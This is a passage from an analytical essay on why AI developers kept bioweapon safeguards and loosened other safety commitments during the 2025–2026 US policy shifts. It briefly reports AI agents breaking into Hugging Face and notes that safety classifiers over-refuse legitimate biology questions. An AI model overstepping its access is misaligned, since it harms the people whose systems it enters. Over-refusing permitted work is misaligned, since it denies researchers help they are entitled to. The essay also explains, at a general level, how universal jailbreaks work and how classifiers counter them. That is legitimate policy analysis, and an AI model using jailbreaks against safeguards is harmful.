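Work on present harms can also go unpublished. An ethicist who moves to a product team will probably publish less, even if the work is the same. Strauss and colleagues note that detailed company records can reveal bias or privacy leaks, which no company wants to advertise. They also found signs that the companies and universities published less research of every kind between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The number of papers on bias could therefore fall faster than the amount of work on it, just as one paper on biology could represent a large testing programme.

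### Which account fits?

The best explanation for the closures is that the companies wanted to save money and ship products faster. Microsoft executives privately cited the race to release products, Twitter was losing money, and Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff to product work. These motives could explain the closures even if people worried about extinction had no influence. Musk is the only person shown to have both feared extinction and decided to close one of these teams, and he was dismissing half of his company at the time.

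The closures fit poorly with the version of the strategy account in which companies raised frontier risks to deflect criticism. A company trying to quiet its critics would have had good reason to keep a team of seven ethicists, who cost Microsoft very little. Closing the team brought Microsoft a run of bad headlines in the same month as the pause letter. OpenAI's failure to give Superalignment the computing power it had promised fits the strategy account better, since a company can win goodwill with a public promise before spending anything on it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* adds that developers have an incentive to design their own safety tests, because they can then shape what regulators ask for.

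The influence account is stronger at explaining where the frontier-risk teams appeared, since the three companies that formed them had founders worried about existential risk. But those companies also had the most capable models, so the capability account predicts much the same pattern. Microsoft's case slightly favors the influence account, because the company was putting GPT-4 into Bing by February 2023 yet built no well-known counterpart to Preparedness or the Frontier Red Team that year. However, Microsoft could leave much of the testing to OpenAI.

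OpenAI's later closures are evidence against a strong version of the view that existential-risk influence explains the turn to bioweapon and cyber risk. The Superalignment team worked on the danger that Sutskever and Altman had feared since before OpenAI existed, and it lasted less than a year. OpenAI kept the team that could score a model's abilities in biology or hacking before its release.

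## Why did bioweapon safeguards outlast the 2025 US retreat from AI regulation?

OpenAI kept its biological-risk testers through its reorganisations of 2024. In January 2025, a US government that opposed most regulation of AI took office. Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons. If companies had built such safeguards mainly to influence American rules, the safeguards should have weakened once those rules became unlikely.

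### How far the government retreated

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, ending its requirement that developers of powerful models report their safety tests. At the Paris summit in February, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. This was the argument that large developers seek safety rules as a barrier to competitors, so a developer that hoped to win such rules by warning of catastrophe could expect little from the new White House.

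In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). On May 22 the House of Representatives also moved away from regulation by passing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate later removed.

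The new administration had little interest in regulating AI developers, but it still worried about biological weapons. CAISI continued to test models with their developers' agreement, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, the day of the House vote. It was the company's first model released under the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic applied them as a precaution and wanted to practise running them before they became necessary. It said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

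The main safeguard in earlier models was their training to refuse dangerous requests. People can sometimes defeat that training with a jailbreak, which words or disguises a request so that the model answers it anyway. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. A jailbreak that extracts a single fact matters much less, so the ASL-3 protections are not meant to hide facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

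The main defence consists of classifiers, separate language models that read what the user sends and what Claude writes, and can block an answer while Claude is producing it. Anthropic built them in three steps:

1. It described prohibited uses, uses that might be acceptable but touch on the same dangers, and clearly harmless uses.
2. It generated artificial questions and answers of each kind.
3. It trained the classifiers on these examples to block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones through.

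At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower programs check conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it can have a model write many variations and train a classifier to recognise them, which it aims to do within days or weeks.

ASL-3 also protects the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft.

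These measures require extra computing power and block some legitimate use. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" but gave no figure for Opus 4. In earlier research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, similar classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 in every 1,000 requests. Anthropic said it had reduced such mistakes considerably before it released Opus 4.

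The refusals mostly affect people who work in biology. Anthropic can exempt organisations it has vetted, but a student or a small laboratory may not qualify. The problem lasted until at least August 2026, when Anthropic loosened its screening.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Keeping them is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it first seems, because a company that cared only about its image might also keep safeguards it could easily afford.

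### What OpenAI switched on

OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and run code for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product to get a "High" rating for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described the rating as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

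The rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards. The company trained the models to refuse more requests for biological help that someone could misuse, and it screened conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the answer is dangerous. This saves computing because most conversations never reach the slower model, but a biologist's ordinary questions will reach it repeatedly.

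OpenAI's decision is especially useful for separating the effects of influence and capability. By then, the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and many of the employees most worried about catastrophe had left. If a strong version of the influence account were correct, safeguards should have weakened after they left. However, the framework those employees had worked under was still in force, and it specified what a High rating required.

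### Other reasons to keep a safeguard

American federal rules were only one of the pressures on these companies. The European Union's AI Act was already law, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. On July 10 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. From August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act.

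European law explains OpenAI's timing better than Anthropic's. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a week after the code came out, while Anthropic released Opus 4 seven weeks before it. But Anthropic could read earlier drafts of the code, so it knew roughly what it would say. The code also lets developers define their own levels of risk and choose their own protections. A company that wanted to do the minimum could have complied with something less burdensome than running classifiers on every conversation with its best model.

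State law was a weaker influence at first, because California's SB 53 did not become law until September 2025, four months after Opus 4's release. The duty to follow a published framework then made it harder for a company to drop safeguards quietly, though the company could still rewrite its framework in public.

The risk of lawsuits also gave companies a reason to keep their safeguards. A company that turned off a filter after its own tests had warned of danger would be in a weak position in court if an attack followed. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and state officials. A promise can therefore create legal trouble even if no law required the company to make it. Avoiding lawsuits is self-interested, but it differs from trying to shape regulation,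 so it does not support the strategy account as critics usually state it.

Anthropic would also keep its filters under any president to protect its commercial reputation. It loses some business from biologists because of the filters, but it would lose far more if investigators traced a pandemic to Claude.

Bioweapon safeguards may have lasted because the Trump administration still cared about biological risk, which is the biggest problem with treating 2025 as a clean experiment. On May 5 Trump signed an order that restricted federal money for dangerous research on pathogens and called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. His AI Action Plan, published on July 23, opposed burdensome regulation and called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. But its biosecurity section would require institutions with federal research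 money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks.

A company acting strategically would have responded to the 2025 retreat by saying less about bias and keeping its biology safeguards, because the new government's concerns about biology had hardly changed. So even if developers had focused on bioweapons as a regulatory strategy, they would be expected to keep those safeguards. Cyberattack safeguards are a poor test of their motives for the same reason. A better test would be whether developers kept a safeguard that the Trump administration disliked, or at least did not care about.

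### Two models on the same day

The simplest explanation for stricter safeguards is that models became more capable, and two models that Anthropic released together allow an unusually good comparison. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower Level 2. Opus 4 had done much better on tests such as planning how to acquire a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on the previous model.

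Anthropic made both models, and both faced the same president, European law and risk of lawsuits. They differed mainly in how well they did on the tests. If Anthropic had wanted only to look responsible, it could have put both models under ASL-3 and announced that its whole new range was protected. The comparison is good evidence that capability decided when the safeguards came on, but much weaker evidence of why Anthropic wrote a rule in 2023 linking safeguards to capability. Anthropic had also published its plans for ASL-3 classifiers in October 2024, before Trump won the election, so much of the work was already under way.

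The evidence for OpenAI is more mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that on one hard biology test, ChatGPT agent answered 4 questions out of 10 correctly, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On many other tests of dangerous skills it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High rating. A small improvement may have been enough for ChatGPT agent to receive that rating, OpenAI may have become more cautious, or its safeguards may have been ready by July. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make biological weapons.

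All this makes the safeguards' survival after the change of government weaker evidence for the influence account. In the invented figures used earlier, a safeguard had an 80% chance of surviving under the influence account and 40% under the strategy account, so seeing it survive would move someone from even odds to 67% for influence. But a self-interested company looks much more likely to keep the safeguard given European law, lawsuits and Washington's continuing interest in biology. If the 40% becomes 65%, the same person should move only to 55%.

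### What the companies loosened

The surviving safeguards are also only part of the record. Over the same period, both companies relaxed some of their written promises.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
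| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | First model under ASL-3 | Stricter |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI | First model with a High rating for biology | Stricter |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its promise to pause training if safeguards fall behind | Looser |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Restricts its own staff's use of a model with a Critical cyber rating | Stricter |

To use the new clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment to its requirements publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Still, under the earlier framework, a competitor's carelessness had not been a reason for OpenAI to lower its own requirements.

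Anthropic's change of May 14 was small but badly timed. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor revision to a footnote. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended the exclusion to any sophisticated insider, such as a skilled employee who decided to steal a model. Anthropic may have been realistic about what its security team could manage, but it made the requirement easier eight days before it first activated the standard.

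The February 2026 rewrite mattered much more. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and regular reports on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

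Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous tests:** its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which was too little to show that they were dangerous but enough to stop the company from arguing that they were safe.
- **Politics:** governments had moved slowly, and the climate had turned against regulation.
- **Cost:** a single company might find the strongest protections impossible. RAND had written that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

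The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

The political retreat did weaken a safeguard, according to Anthropic itself. On the strategy account, the company dropped an expensive promise to pause once regulators were unlikely to object. On the influence account, people who fear catastrophe may have thought that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that only a law could make everyone stop. The removal of the promise is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

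The timing makes the less flattering explanation slightly more likely. On February 10 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that attached duties to such thresholds. The promise was easy to keep while dangerous models were years away, and Anthropic withdrew it as they came closer. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment and now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

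Anthropic kept its biology filters after the rewrite. It wrote that it had been improving them since May 2025 and that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers. The company thus kept a safeguard with a known, moderate cost and dropped a promise whose cost could have been enormous. A mixture of conviction and commercial pressure explains this choice more easily than conviction alone, since the dropped promise covered the dangers that Anthropic's founders feared most.

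### Washington comes back

Federal indifference to AI regulation ended in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave only selected organisations access to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. Goldman reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then suggested that the government might check AI models before release "just like an FDA drug".

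Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration scaled back its plan to review advanced AI. The administration reportedly considered compulsory reviews but dropped them. Trump was due to sign a voluntary version on May 21, but postponed it because he thought it might endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was to cut the government's early access to a model from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

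The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a secret test of models' hacking skills. If a model scored above a certain level, its developer could let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access. A separate programme would coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, though the firm wondered whether officials might use the early access to press developers for concessions.

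CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order would change much. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. The order's test concerned hacking, so it gave developers no new reason to keep their biology filters. CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that officials finished the voluntary testing scheme in August but did not publish it.

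In September six companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". But the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

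This sequence is some of the best evidence for the capability account, because the government that changed its position had not wanted to regulate. Officials who had dismissed safety rules in 2025 began to discuss them when a model could threaten banks. The staff and funders who worried about extinction had little influence over Trump's advisers, who had spent the previous year attacking them.

It also shows that little of the period can be used as a test. Federal regulation looked unlikely for about fifteen months, from January 2025 to April 2026. But if the test requires that no major government was about to impose duties on developers, it ended at the latest with the European code in July 2025, after less than six months. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the only decision to add safeguards that falls clearly within those months, and European duties were then ten weeks away. Six months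 may also be too short to show whether a company was abandoning a safeguard, because dismantling one takes time.

### A delay that no law required

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, announced in November 2026, is harder to explain as compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He also called for slower AI development and for legislation requiring outside testing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. He said no incident had prompted it. By contrast, OpenAI had paused training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face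 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January and moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was not specifically about biology, although better security would also make it harder to steal a model and run it without filters.

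Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the sacrifice was smaller, estimating that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue. Another of Amodei's measures, a trial 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, could have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, according to Lifland's model.

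Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one in the lead. The November decision is better evidence of conviction than the September appeal, because a delay by Anthropic alone would shorten its lead, while a slowdown by all developers would preserve it.

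The delay also came at a politically convenient time. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and WilmerHale expected more congressional investigations in the new year. No law required the delay, but regulation was again a prospect, so a company that wanted a say in the next round of legislation had a good reason to show restraint in November 2026 that it had lacked in May 2025.

Outsiders could not easily tell what Anthropic had given up by declaring a pause in pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished training one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Others replied that falsely claiming a pause would be reckless because an employee could expose it. Independent evaluators may be able to check whether the computers reserved for pretraining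 were really doing something else, since Anthropic had recently begun giving them roughly the same access as its own employees.
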